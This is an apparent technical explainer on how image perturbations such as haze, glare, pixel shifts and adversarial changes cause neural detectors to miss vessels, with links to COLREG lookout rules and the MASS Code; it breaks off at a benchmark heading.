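# Missed Vessels: How Small Image Changes Defeat Object Detection in Marine Navigation

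## What a vessel detector does and what counts as a miss

A vessel detector is a neural network that takes an image from a camera on or near the water and returns boxes around ships, buoys, small craft and anything else a vessel might hit. Each box has a class, such as "fishing boat", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ships that navigate partly or wholly by camera rely on these boxes to identify what lies ahead. A missed detection, or miss, occurs when a real object gets no box.

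Suppose a detector puts a box around a small boat half a kilometre off the bow, with a score of 0.53. In the next video frame, the light on the water has shifted slightly and the score is 0.48. The system discards everything under 0.5, so it shows open sea, though a person would struggle to find a difference between the two frames. These numbers are invented, but *Albireo* (2026), a paper on video detection in general rather than at sea, calls this event "detector flicker" and attributes it to partial occlusion, changes of light or scale, and motion blur.

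Losing a vessel for a single frame is mostly harmless. At ten frames a second and a closing speed of 20 knots, the two vessels get about a metre closer during one missed frame. If the miss lasts fifty seconds, they get about half a kilometre closer.

### The look-out duty

Ships at sea follow a common set of traffic rules called COLREG, which took effect in July 1977. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, summarises them in *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*. Rule 5, as reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions, so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision.

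Rule 5 does not mention cameras, but in its FAQ the U.S. Coast Guard applies the lookout duty to unmanned craft too. It emphasizes the act of watching rather than the person who does it, and treats radar as secondary to sight and hearing. On that reading, a camera with a detector is an aid on a crewed bridge but has to do much of the primary lookout work on a crewless boat.

In May 2026, IMO adopted a separate code for ships that sail themselves, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, or MASS Code. It is voluntary and covers cargo ships. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a binding version to enter into force. COLREG still applies under the code. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), relying on a February draft, describes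 an added requirement that the self-navigation system "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation".

Collision-avoidance software starts from a list of objects. Under Rule 7, a mariner must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, and Rule 8 calls for action in ample time. To follow these rules, the software needs several positions of the other vessel to work out whether the bearing is steady. If the detector reports nothing, the software has no bearing, computes no risk and plans no manoeuvre, so the ship holds her course unless radar, an AIS radio message from the other vessel or a person on watch provides the missing information.

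Rule 7 also requires vessels to assume a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt. This is hard to apply to a detector. A watchkeeper who half-sees something can keep looking, but a simple system discards a box that scores 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5, so its later stages get no sign that something might be there.

### From the camera to the planner

The camera produces a frame, a grid of coloured pixels, which the detector turns into a list of detections. *Visual Trajectory Prediction of Vessels for Inland Navigation* (2025) represents each detection as a bounding box *b*, a class *c* and a confidence *e*. A detection threshold then removes every box whose confidence is too low. The tracker matches the remaining boxes with those from earlier frames to form tracks, each a record of one vessel's movement. The planner uses these tracks to estimate where each vessel is heading, then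 chooses the ship's own course and speed.

A miss early in this chain can cause larger errors later. Some trackers wait for several detections before they report an object, and *Albireo* points out that with such a tracker, a flicker can make the object disappear for several frames. *DMSORT* (2025), which presents a tracker for unmanned vessels, shows competing methods starting late or losing targets where small boats crowd together and motion blurs the image. The comparison is visual and uses scenes selected to show the paper's own method, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how often it occurs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, warn that detection failures can lead directly to collisions.

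### Counting hits and misses

Testers score a detector on images in which people have already drawn the true boxes. They compare each detected box with a true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Testers commonly count an IoU of 0.5 or more as a match.

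Suppose an image contains 10 vessels and the detector returns 11 boxes that pass the threshold. Eight of the boxes each match a different vessel. Recall, the share of real objects found, is 8/10 = 0.8, and the miss rate is 0.2. The two vessels without an accepted box are misses, also called false negatives. The other three boxes, around a wave crest, a glint and a patch of foam, are false alarms. Recall ignores false alarms, so it means little unless the tester also reports the threshold and the number of false alarms.

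Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. If one of the two missed vessels had a box with a score of 0.41, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raises recall to 0.9 but also lets in everything else that scored between 0.4 and 0.5. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) gives some idea of how much that could be at sea. Its camera software looks for moving patches in the image instead of using a neural detector, so waves, glints and foam can all set it off. A second stage, which judged the patches by their appearance, rejected 11,634 of 26,316 proposals, or 44.2%. The share would differ for a neural network, but the clutter is the same. A crew that gets an alarm for every wave crest will soon ignore the alarms, so designers can't just push the threshold towards zero.

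The same position error also lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Suppose the true box is 4 by 4 pixels and the detector returns a box of the same size, one pixel too far right and one too low. The boxes share 9 pixels and cover 23 together, so the IoU is 0.39 and the match fails. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.96. A test can therefore record both a miss and a false alarm when the box would have been accurate enough for a navigator.

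### What changes the image

A perturbation is any change to the image that leaves the object present. Natural conditions such as fog, rain, glare or failing light can cause one, and so can faults in the camera or image processing, such as an unfocused lens, dead pixels or compression that blurs fine detail. Someone can also create one deliberately by altering pixels or placing a printed pattern in the scene.

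Categories of image change overlap. A droplet on the lens, for example, comes from the weather but sits on the camera. Wang and colleagues group corruptions into lighting, weather, camera movement and digital processing. They put two kinds of noise under lighting, along with brightness and contrast, although noise arises in the sensor. Like most of the literature, they separate robustness to natural corruptions from robustness to adversarial attack.

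What a test can establish depends on whether the image change comes from fog, a fault or an attacker. Fog occurs regardless of a particular detector's weak points, so it makes sense to ask how often fog occurs and how often the detector fails in it. A fault may affect every frame until someone cleans or replaces the part, which makes a long run of misses more likely than scattered ones. An attacker searches for a change that makes this particular detector fail, so a low failure rate under random changes gives little protection against an attack.

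### Missed, or really invisible

Some misses say nothing bad about the detector, because the vessel is no longer in the picture in any useful sense. Haze shows where the line runs. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, give the usual model:

*g = f·t + A(1 − t)*

Here *f* is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, *g* is its brightness in haze, *A* is the brightness of the haze itself, and *t* is the fraction of light that gets through. A boat and the water right beside it are at about the same distance, so *t* is the same for both. The *A* terms therefore cancel when one brightness is subtracted from the other, and the difference between boat and water is *t* times what it was in clear air.

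With *t* = 0.9, the boat loses a tenth of its contrast and anyone can still see it. A detector that misses it is brittle, because a small change in the input has produced a large change in the output. With *t* = 0.01, a brightness difference of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 shrinks to 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004). Almost no trace of the boat remains in the image, so the miss reflects the limit of the camera.

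Both misses are dangerous, but mariners have a routine for thick fog. They know they cannot see, so they slow down. COLREG defines restricted visibility by fog, mist, falling snow, heavy rainstorms, sandstorms and similar causes, and Rule 6 lists the state of visibility first among the factors for determining a safe speed. A brittle miss can happen in visibility that nobody aboard would call restricted, and the detector then returns the same empty list as it would for empty water.

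Test results can obscure the difference between missing a vessel that any watchkeeper would have spotted and missing one that nobody could have. Wang and colleagues apply each simulated corruption at five levels, from negligible to severe, and one of their measures averages over all five. A fall in that average may include both kinds of miss.

### Why the sea is a hard subject

Distance probably does the most damage. Take a camera with 1,080 rows of pixels and a vertical field of view of 40 degrees. A boat that stands three metres out of the water is about nine pixels tall at 500 metres and a little over two pixels tall at two kilometres. Almost any blur or noise is large compared with an object of that size. (Why the score then falls is a matter of how the network processes those few pixels.)

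A distant boat also tends to sit close to the horizon, which is often the brightest part of the scene. Low sun there can block much of the camera's view, and Wang and colleagues note that reflections off the water make glare worse than on land. *Maritime vision datasets for autonomous navigation* (Jungbauer, Huang and Mayer, 2025) also mentions complex backgrounds of waves and reflections, and lenses that may be stained.

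The background also moves. A camera on a quay can find ships by subtracting the still parts of the scene, but wakes move too, and *Robust Ship Detection and Tracking Using Modified ViBe and Backwash Cancellation Algorithm* (2026) treats distinguishing ships from wakes as part of the basic task. When the camera is on a vessel, its own motion shifts the whole picture. With the camera just described, one degree of pitch causes a shift of about 26 pixels, more than ten times the height of the boat in the image at two kilometres. A tracker that searches for the boat near its last position in the image has to allow for that shift, and during a long exposure the same motion smears the boat across its surroundings.

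### The images behind the evidence

Three public datasets appear repeatedly in the marine tests: SeaShips, the Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD) and Shared Situational Awareness between Vessels (SSAVE). The details below come from Wang and colleagues, who used all three.

| Dataset | Material | Camera position | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShips | 7,000 released images | On shore | Six ship types, from ore carriers to fishing boats |
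| SMD | 51 visible-light videos | 40 on shore, 11 on board | Singapore waters, ten classes of object |
| SSAVE | 827 images | On a moving barge or on a drone | Belgian inland waterways, with markers on the water |

Published dataset sizes vary. For SeaShips, Jungbauer and colleagues list 31,455 images, more than four times the number in the online release. For SMD they list 36 videos, because they count only annotated visible-light material. These videos provide 20,367 images and 192,980 labelled objects, or more than nine objects per image, against about 1.3 in SeaShips. The typical SeaShips image therefore shows one ship, usually of a type much larger than the boat in the opening example. High recall on SeaShips is weak evidence that a detector will find a dinghy or the vessels in a crowded anchorage.

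For SMD, Wang and colleagues merged all ten classes into one, "object", because several had very few examples. A detector therefore gets full credit for finding a ferry even if it cannot tell a ferry from a buoy. This is defensible for collision avoidance, since a ship has to keep clear of both, although a ship's duties under COLREG differ by the kind of vessel it meets.

The camera positions are a bigger worry. All of SeaShips and about four fifths of the SMD videos were filmed from land. A shore camera does not pitch and roll or get spray from a bow wave on its lens. It also probably records mostly ships passing across the view, whereas a vessel on a collision course keeps a steady bearing and grows slowly in nearly the same place in the image. The SSAVE pictures taken from the barge are closer to a navigator's view, but SSAVE is by far the smallest of the three datasets and shows inland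 waterways rather than open sea.

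## How a small change in the image removes a detection

A detector turns an image into boxes in several stages, and it can lose a boat at any of them. The network first condenses the pixels into features, which are numbers that represent patterns such as an edge or a mast. It then forms candidate boxes from the features and scores each one. The detector discards boxes that score below the detection threshold, and many detectors then delete boxes that look like duplicates.

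Most experiments on these stages use everyday photographs, particularly those in COCO, a public collection with 80 classes of object, including boats. Marine detectors use the same network designs, so the same mechanisms apply, though the percentages may differ.

### From pixels to features

Detectors often shrink the frame before analysing it. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) uses the detector YOLOv8s with input images of 640 by 640 pixels. Fitting a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels into that format reduces every length to a third. A three-metre-high boat at 500 metres, about nine pixels tall in the camera described earlier, shrinks to about three pixels. At two kilometres, it is less than one pixel tall and blends with the water around it. A larger input format avoids some of this loss but takes more computation per frame.

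The network then slides small filters over the image, an operation called convolution. Each filter multiplies a patch of pixels by learned weights and adds up the results, so the sum is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns. Between layers, the network lowers the resolution (downsampling), which reduces computation and lets each filter cover more of the scene.

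Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, note that the finest grid on which the detector RetinaNet places boxes is eight times coarser than the input. Each cell therefore covers 64 pixels. A boat measuring three by six pixels fills 18 of them, and the other 46 show water. A ship 100 pixels long spans about a dozen cells, so the detector can lose the evidence in one or two of them and still draw a box around the ship.

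### Shifts of a single pixel

Downsampling also makes the result depend on exactly where the boat falls on the pixel grid. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows this with a row of eight numbers: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common form of downsampling, splits the row into pairs and keeps the larger number from each, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one place, every pair contains one 0 and one 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the pattern is lost.

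Signal engineers call this effect aliasing. It occurs when samples are too far apart to capture the detail, and the standard remedy is to blur before sampling. With Zhang's blur, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ but are closer to each other.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested image classifiers, which name the object in a picture without locating it. When they shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel, the network's first choice of class changed in up to 30% of them. The 30% figure comes from photographs they had shrunk and placed on a larger background, unlike the training images. For ordinary crops, their tabulated figures range from 5% to 14%. The effect grew with depth, as the downsampling steps accumulated. One of their networks downsamples by a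 factor of 60 overall, so they expect its output to stay exactly the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Detectors have the same weakness. Manfredi and Wang placed each COCO validation image in a black frame at four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction, and ran three detectors on all four versions. They picked the most and the least favourable position for each image and compared the two sets of results by mAP50, a score out of 100 that summarises detection performance over all confidence thresholds, with a box counted as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The gap between best and worst was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet.

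The gap is much larger than the loss from a typical shift because the extremes were chosen separately for each image. The score on unshifted images was roughly midway between them, so a one-pixel shift improves results about as much as it worsens them. On a pitching vessel, the picture moves by many pixels from frame to frame. A boat with a middling confidence score can therefore be detected in one frame and missed in the next, while the average score over a test set hardly changes.

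Manfredi and Wang retrained RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with Zhang's blurring method, which shrank the gaps by only about 30% and lowered RetinaNet's mAP50 on unshifted images by 1.6 points. They also gave CenterNet an output grid as fine as its input, but its gap fell only from 8.1 to 7.6, so the coarseness of the final grid explains little of the problem.

These studies predate the current detectors. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still struggle with small realistic transformations. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five newer or still common detectors, including YOLO26M and the transformer-based RF-DETR. When they moved an object elsewhere in the same image and filled the gap, average precision stayed at about 94% of its original level. However, their moves were not one-pixel shifts, and average precision would not reveal flicker.

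### Texture and fine detail

Small disturbances do more damage if the network depends on small details. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and compared how people and four classifiers labeled the objects. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of the classifier ResNet-50 matched the texture 77.9% of the time.

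The classifiers also did much worse than people on plain black silhouettes, which is roughly how a vessel looks against a low sun. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the networks had not been trained on such images, which may explain some of the difference.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the main finding, arguing that a picture with conflicting cues forces the network to choose between them and so does not measure how much it needs either one. Its experiments instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time and found no inherent texture bias but a pronounced reliance on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Models for satellite and aerial images, however, were strongly sensitive to texture. The paper acknowledges that the suppression is imperfect, because removing texture leaves traces of it and can introduce artefacts.

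Whether a detector relies on texture or on short pieces of edge probably makes little difference for a distant boat. Both features span only a few pixels, and blur, noise or compression damages them before it hides the overall outline. A person can still recognise a large blurred ship from its outline, but a boat three pixels tall has little outline to recognise.

### Forming a candidate box

Detectors of the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") predict boxes from the cells of a grid in one pass through the network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the original YOLO could not detect small objects separately if they fell in the same cell. Two dinghies side by side in the distance could therefore produce one box. Later versions use finer grids, so objects share a cell less often.

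RT-DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. *First qualitative observations on deep learning vision model YOLO and DETR* (2023) describes how it selects a fixed number of image features as "object queries" and refines each into a box. The detector can also miss a boat during this selection, either because haze has weakened the boat's features or because a field of bright glints now ranks above them.

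In both designs, then, a boat may never get its own box, and no threshold will recover it. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried to find out how common this is by cutting single objects out of COCO pictures, pasting them onto other natural backgrounds and counting misses at a threshold of 0.25. Misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector.

They then ranked the pairings of object and scene type by how often the two occur together in a large photo collection, and checked whether each object still had a candidate box with an IoU of at least 0.5, whatever its score. In the least common fifth of pairings, the share of objects with such a candidate fell by 22.5%, while the average top score of the candidates fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall.

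The score comparison leaves out the objects that were affected most, because Zlotnikov and colleagues could compare scores only for objects that kept a candidate. Pasting can also create unnatural edges, but they found a similar, weaker pattern in untouched photographs, where objects in the most unusual surroundings were missed 29% to 66% more often than those in the middle fifth. A new background is a far bigger change than a slight haze, so the missing candidates explain failures in unfamiliar scenes better than they explain flicker between two nearly identical frames.

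In the same tests, shrinking an object within its picture raised misses by 106% on average across the five detectors, and enlarging it lowered them by 8.5%. Rotating the object raised misses by 94%. This may matter on a rolling ship, although there the whole scene tilts, not just one object.

### The margin at the threshold

Once a boat has a candidate box, whether the detector keeps it depends on the margin between the box's score and the threshold. Suppose the score is 0.34 and the threshold is 0.30. The margin is easier to work with in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because detectors commonly compute a raw number on this scale and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.34 corresponds to −0.663 and a score of 0.30 to −0.847, so the margin is about 0.18.

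Now suppose the score depends on 2,400 input values, such as a patch of 40 by 20 pixels with three colours each. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and each value has a gradient of size 0.02. If one value changes by a small amount, the log-odds change by 0.02 times that amount. The smallest possible step is one grey level, or 1/255. If every value moves by one grey level in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up:

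*2,400 × 0.02 × 1/255 ≈ 0.19*

This is slightly more than the margin, so the score drops just below 0.30 and the box disappears. Nobody would see the difference between the two images.

If the values move by one grey level at random instead, up or down, most of the effects cancel. The typical change grows with the square root of the number of values:

*√2,400 × 0.02 × 1/255 ≈ 0.004*

The typical effect of random changes is about a fiftieth of the worst case. By this estimate, random changes would have to reach about 48 grey levels before their typical effect matched the margin, and a person would see changes that large as heavy grain.

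All of this is a linear approximation with invented numbers. It holds the gradients fixed while the image changes, which is reasonable for a change of one grey level but poor for a change of 48.

The effect of natural disturbances falls between that of random noise and the worst case. Haze or a change of exposure moves neighbouring pixels together, so the effects cancel less than with random noise. If 60% of the values move in the harmful direction and 40% in the helpful one, a fifth of the worst-case effect remains, and a change of five grey levels is enough to cause the miss. A detector that passes a test with random noise may therefore still fail in thin haze, and passing is even weaker evidence that it will withstand an attacker who computes the harmful direction.

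The same arithmetic helps to explain why small boats are affected most. A boat of two by four pixels has 24 input values. If its score is again 0.34 and the worst-case effect is the same as before, each value now has a gradient of 2. Random changes cancel less when there are only 24 of them, so noise of one grey level typically shifts the log-odds by √24 × 2/255, or about 0.04, ten times the shift for the larger boat. Sensor noise of five grey levels then typically shifts the log-odds by about the whole margin, and the small boat drops below the threshold in roughly one frame in six. For the larger boat, the same noise typically produces a shift of only a tenth of the margin.

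A box that falls just short of the threshold still exists inside the detector. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* uses a threshold of 0.001 because weak detections are part of what it studies, and a conventional threshold would have removed them. A lower threshold helps with misses of this kind, but it also causes the false alarms discussed earlier.

### When two vessels count as one

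A YOLO-type detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for the same vessel. Non-maximum suppression removes the extra boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats the process with the highest-scoring box that remains. The procedure cannot distinguish two boxes on one vessel from boxes on two vessels, one partly behind the other.

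Suppose a detector draws boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, around two vessels and scores them 0.85 and 0.70, with a suppression limit of 0.45. When one box lies 39 pixels to the right of the other, they share 61 pixel columns and cover 139 together. The IoU is 0.44, and both boxes survive. If the boxes move two pixels closer, the IoU rises to 63/137, or 0.46, and the detector deletes the box that scored 0.70. That score was already far above any usual score threshold, so lowering the threshold would not bring the box back. For boxes 25 pixels wide, a shift of half a pixel has the same effect, and a slight disturbance of the image can move a predicted box that far even if neither vessel has moved.

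A dinghy in front of a ferry is fairly safe from this error, because a small box inside a large one has a low IoU with it. Boxes of similar size are more at risk, such as those around clustered fishing boats, or around a nearby yacht and a distant freighter that look equally big. Many detectors compare only boxes of the same class, so the freighter's box would not remove the yacht's. This protection is lost when the detector has only one class, as in the tests where Wang and colleagues merged all ten classes of the Singapore Maritime Dataset.

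Suppression can also cause a change at one boat to remove the detection of another. Suppose boats A, B and C lie in a row, with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and B's box overlaps both neighbours' boxes beyond the limit. The detector keeps A, deletes B and keeps C. If a glint lowers A's score to 0.75, B ranks first and the detector deletes both A and C. Only one box remains for the three boats, although nothing has changed at C.

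In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) suggest such chain reactions as one possible explanation for what happened when they cut objects out of some photographs and pasted them at different positions in others. The detector missed an elephant in a living room in many positions, and in some of those it also stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room. Across 29 images, and by a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object affected the detection of the original objects in 4.5% of positions even when it covered none of them. The study did not isolate how much suppression contributed.

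A change in how boxes are ranked can also affect detection of a single vessel. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) shows a detector that returns three boxes for an object both before and after a small shift. One box fits well both times, with an IoU of about 0.7, but the order of the three scores changes. If a poorly placed box scores highest and suppresses the good one, a tester records a miss and a false alarm.

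RT-DETR avoids suppression altogether. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023) explains that its training matches each true object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns to return one box per object. A user sets only a score threshold, whereas YOLOv8 also needs an IoU limit. Two vessels that drift from an IoU of 0.44 to 0.46 are no problem for such a detector. (Some recent YOLO versions have dropped suppression as well.)

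Doing without non-maximum suppression removes one cause of misses but leaves the others. In the background tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, misses rose by 90%, 152% and 184% for the three transformer detectors and by 159% for YOLO26M, so neither design did clearly better. CenterNet was the most sensitive to shifts of the detectors that Manfredi and Wang tested, and the only one without ordinary non-maximum suppression.

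### Which pixels a detection depends on

A box can also vanish when no pixel of the object changes. In one picture that Rosenfeld and colleagues examined, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. When they blanked everything except the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random values, the label changed to "dog".

In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) studied this dependence in YOLO11n, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, using thousands of COCO images with exactly one detection each. For each detection, they looked for a minimal sufficient pixel set, which is enough to produce the detection when the rest of the image is masked with a neutral value, but no longer enough if any pixel is removed. Their software finds such a set by covering parts of the image, ranking the pixels by their effect on the result and building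 up the set from that ranking.

In 62% of 5,437 YOLO detections and 63% of 2,717 RT-DETR detections, at least part of the set lay outside the box. These percentages are less striking than they seem, because a single pixel outside the box is enough to count, and a network may need a strip of background to register an outline at all. Sets wholly outside the box were rare, at under 1% for YOLO and about 7% for RT-DETR.

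The average share of the sufficient pixels that lies inside the box is more informative. For YOLO detections with scores above 0.91, it was 94%. For those with scores between 0.20 and 0.29, it was 53%, so almost half of the sufficient pixels were outside the box. The share also fell for RT-DETR, from 85% to 22%, although the lower figure is based on only 22 detections.

Detectors often give distant boats low confidence scores. If marine detectors behave like the ones measured, the box around such a boat may depend heavily on the water, wake or horizon beside it, and a glint there could remove the box without changing the boat's own pixels. Confirming this would require repeating the measurement on marine images.

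Navaratnarajah and colleagues also changed the sufficient pixels to test whether the detection would fail. Simple changes such as blur or noise removed 7.8% of YOLO detections when applied to the sufficient pixels inside the box and 3.3% when applied to those outside it. For RT-DETR, both figures were about 0.1%. Their full method, BlackCAtt, searches within the sufficient pixels for a small change that makes the detection fail. With visible distortion capped at the same low level, noise over the whole image removed 0.29% of YOLO detections, noise around the edge of the box removed 10%, and the versions of BlackCAtt removed 28% to 33%.

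The contrast resembles the one in the margin calculation, where the pattern of a change mattered far more than its size. However, some of BlackCAtt's advantage comes from trying many placements on each image and keeping the most effective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pattern.

About two thirds of the YOLO detections still survived. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that an image may contain several sufficient sets of pixels, and that BlackCAtt disturbs only one. A detector might still find a large ship from its superstructure when glare hides the bow, but a boat a few pixels across gives it far fewer alternative sets to use.

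## Fog, rain, glare and other natural disturbances

Testing a detector in real fog is slow because the tester has to wait for fog, and then someone has to draw boxes around vessels that are barely visible in the recording. Many testers therefore take a clear photograph and use a formula to add the weather. The boxes drawn on the clear photograph stay valid, and the tester can reuse the same scene with several strengths of fog or rain. The test's accuracy depends on how well the formula reproduces real weather, so it helps to know what each formula includes and leaves out.

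### Haze and distance

The haze model introduced earlier, *g = f·t + A(1 − t)*, contains the fraction *t* of light that gets through. This fraction depends on distance. Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, use the standard law, under which light fades exponentially on its way through haze:

*t = exp(−βd)*

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *β* measures how strongly the haze weakens light per unit of distance. By convention, visibility *V* is the distance at which 2% of an object's contrast remains, about the least a human eye can make out. Setting exp(−*βV*) to 0.02 gives *β* = 3.912/*V*.

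Suppose visibility is 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres), so *β* is 1.956 per mile, and a hull in clear air is 60 grey levels darker than its background on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At a quarter of a mile, *t* is exp(−0.489) = 0.61, and the hull keeps about 37 of its 60 levels. At one mile, *t* is exp(−1.956) = 0.14, which leaves 8 to 9 levels. At two miles, about one level remains. These figures are approximate because the formula describes light, while cameras store brightness on a compressed scale.

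The calculation also works for a hull seen against the sky at the horizon. In haze, that strip of sky has brightness *A*, so it differs from the hull by *A − g* = *t(A − f)*. The clear-air contrast again shrinks by the factor *t*.

Visibility can overstate the useful range of a camera. An object at half that distance has already lost 86% of its contrast, whatever the visibility is. At three quarters of the distance, 5% remains, which is about three grey levels for the hull in the example. Sensor noise does not shrink with the contrast. Noise of five grey levels hardly matters when the hull stands out by 37 levels, but it is more than half the contrast that remains at one mile.

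Feng and colleagues used this law to build a test set of 12,312 images in Unity3D, a game engine. They rendered the same ships, positions and camera angles at 11 levels of visibility from 300 to 4,000 metres, changing only the haze. They then tested the detector YOLO11, trained on real images from the Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD), on the full set. The table shows its mAP50 at six of the visibility levels.

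| Visibility | mAP50 | Share of the value at 4,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 69.5 | 100% |
| 2,000 m | 58.7 | 84% |
| 1,000 m | 46.6 | 67% |
| 800 m | 42.4 | 61% |
| 500 m | 15.6 | 22% |
| 300 m | 7.8 | 11% |

Feng and colleagues class visibility between 2,000 and 4,000 metres as a range in which traffic normally moves without restriction, but the detector already loses 16% of its score across that range. The score falls most steeply between 800 and 500 metres, by almost two thirds.

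These scores combine misses caused by a brittle detector with misses of vessels that the haze has hidden. They cover ships at all distances, and when visibility is 500 metres, a ship one kilometre away keeps less than a thousandth of its contrast, too little for any detector to find it. The score of 69.5 in the thinnest haze also reflects any accuracy the detector lost in moving from real photographs to rendered ones. The decline from one row to the next is more reliable than any single score because only the haze changed.

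Feng and colleagues labelled every picture with its visibility in metres. Earlier simulations put less emphasis on measured visibility. In one of these, *Aeolus Ocean*, Vekinis and Perantonis (2023) used Unity to render a sea with fog, rain, snow and changing daylight, mainly to train a simulated boat to navigate by the collision rules. They fine-tuned a small detector on 6,226 pictures, of which 3,695 were real photographs of boats. The test pictures came from the same mixture as the training pictures, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that the detector works in real fog.

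### Low light, rain and snow

For low light, Liu and colleagues give a model with two parts:

*g = f^γ + n*

Brightness ranges from 0 to 1, an exponent *γ* above 1 darkens the image, and *n* is sensor noise. If a hull has a brightness of 0.2 and the water beside it 0.4, they differ by 51 grey levels. With *γ* = 3, the values become 0.008 and 0.064, and the difference falls to 14 levels.

Noise of ten levels is then nearly as large as the difference in any single pixel. A detector can still find a large ship, because the noise averages out over many pixels. The average error is about 0.3 levels over 1,000 pixels, but about 3.5 levels over the eight pixels of a distant boat.

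Part of the noise, called shot noise, comes from light arriving as separate particles (photons). A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100 (1%) between exposures, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10 (10%). A better sensor cannot remove shot noise. The camera can only reduce it relative to the signal by collecting more light, through a larger lens or a longer exposure.

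The usual model of rain adds a layer of bright streaks *R* to the clear picture:

*g = f + R*

A snowflake can hide what lies behind it, so the model for snow blends instead of adding:

*g = f(1 − S) + M·S*

*S* is 0 where there is no snow and 1 where a flake blocks the view completely, and *M* is the colour of the snow. For mixed weather, Liu and colleagues apply darkness first, then rain or snow, then haze.

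The rain formula adds streaks but leaves the ship behind them at full contrast. Real heavy rain also dims distant objects, much as haze does. A test with streaks alone therefore shows whether the detector copes with clutter, but leaves untested how far away it can detect ships in a downpour.

### Droplets, glare and motion

A drop of water on the lens or the bridge window bends light, so the pixels it covers show a different part of the scene. They are also blurred, because the drop is too close for the camera to focus on. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues place drops at random on a virtual pane of glass and trace the light through each one. They paint pixels black where light cannot pass through the edge of a drop, which reproduces the dark rim seen in real photographs. They then blur the drops with a disc that is typically 7 to 20 pixels across. The larger discs could cover the boat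 that is nine pixels tall at half a kilometre.

Unlike rain streaks, a droplet stays in the same place in the image from frame to frame. A vessel on a collision course also stays in nearly the same place as long as the ship holds its course, so a droplet can keep blocking the view of it. Pitch and roll occasionally move the vessel out from behind a small drop, but a large smear of salt water may hide it for much of the approach.

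Sun glare destroys information by saturating the sensor. Suppose a boat has a grey level of 100 and the water behind it 160. If glare adds 180 to both, the values should be 280 and 340, but the camera records 255 for each. No later processing can restore the 60-level difference. Moderate haze, however, leaves a small difference that processing can stretch.

Wang and colleagues simulate glare with a bright disc and four thin spikes, centred on the upper edge of the box around a ship. In an image 1,080 pixels high, the disc has a radius of 50 to 90 pixels. The glare's position makes the test demanding, since the sun is rarely directly behind the vessel of interest. But the test is too easy in another way, because it omits the glittering path of sunlight across the waves, which could hide a small boat.

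Motion blur occurs when the picture moves during the exposure. With the camera described earlier, one degree of pitch shifts the scene by about 26 pixels. If the bow rises at five degrees per second and the exposure lasts a twentieth of a second, the scene moves 6.5 pixels. A boat two kilometres away, a little over two pixels tall, is then smeared across three times its height and keeps about a third of its contrast. A ship 100 pixels tall gets soft edges but keeps its full contrast in the middle. At dusk, the camera needs longer exposures to limit shot noise, and these increase the blur.

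### A benchmark with 25 corruptions

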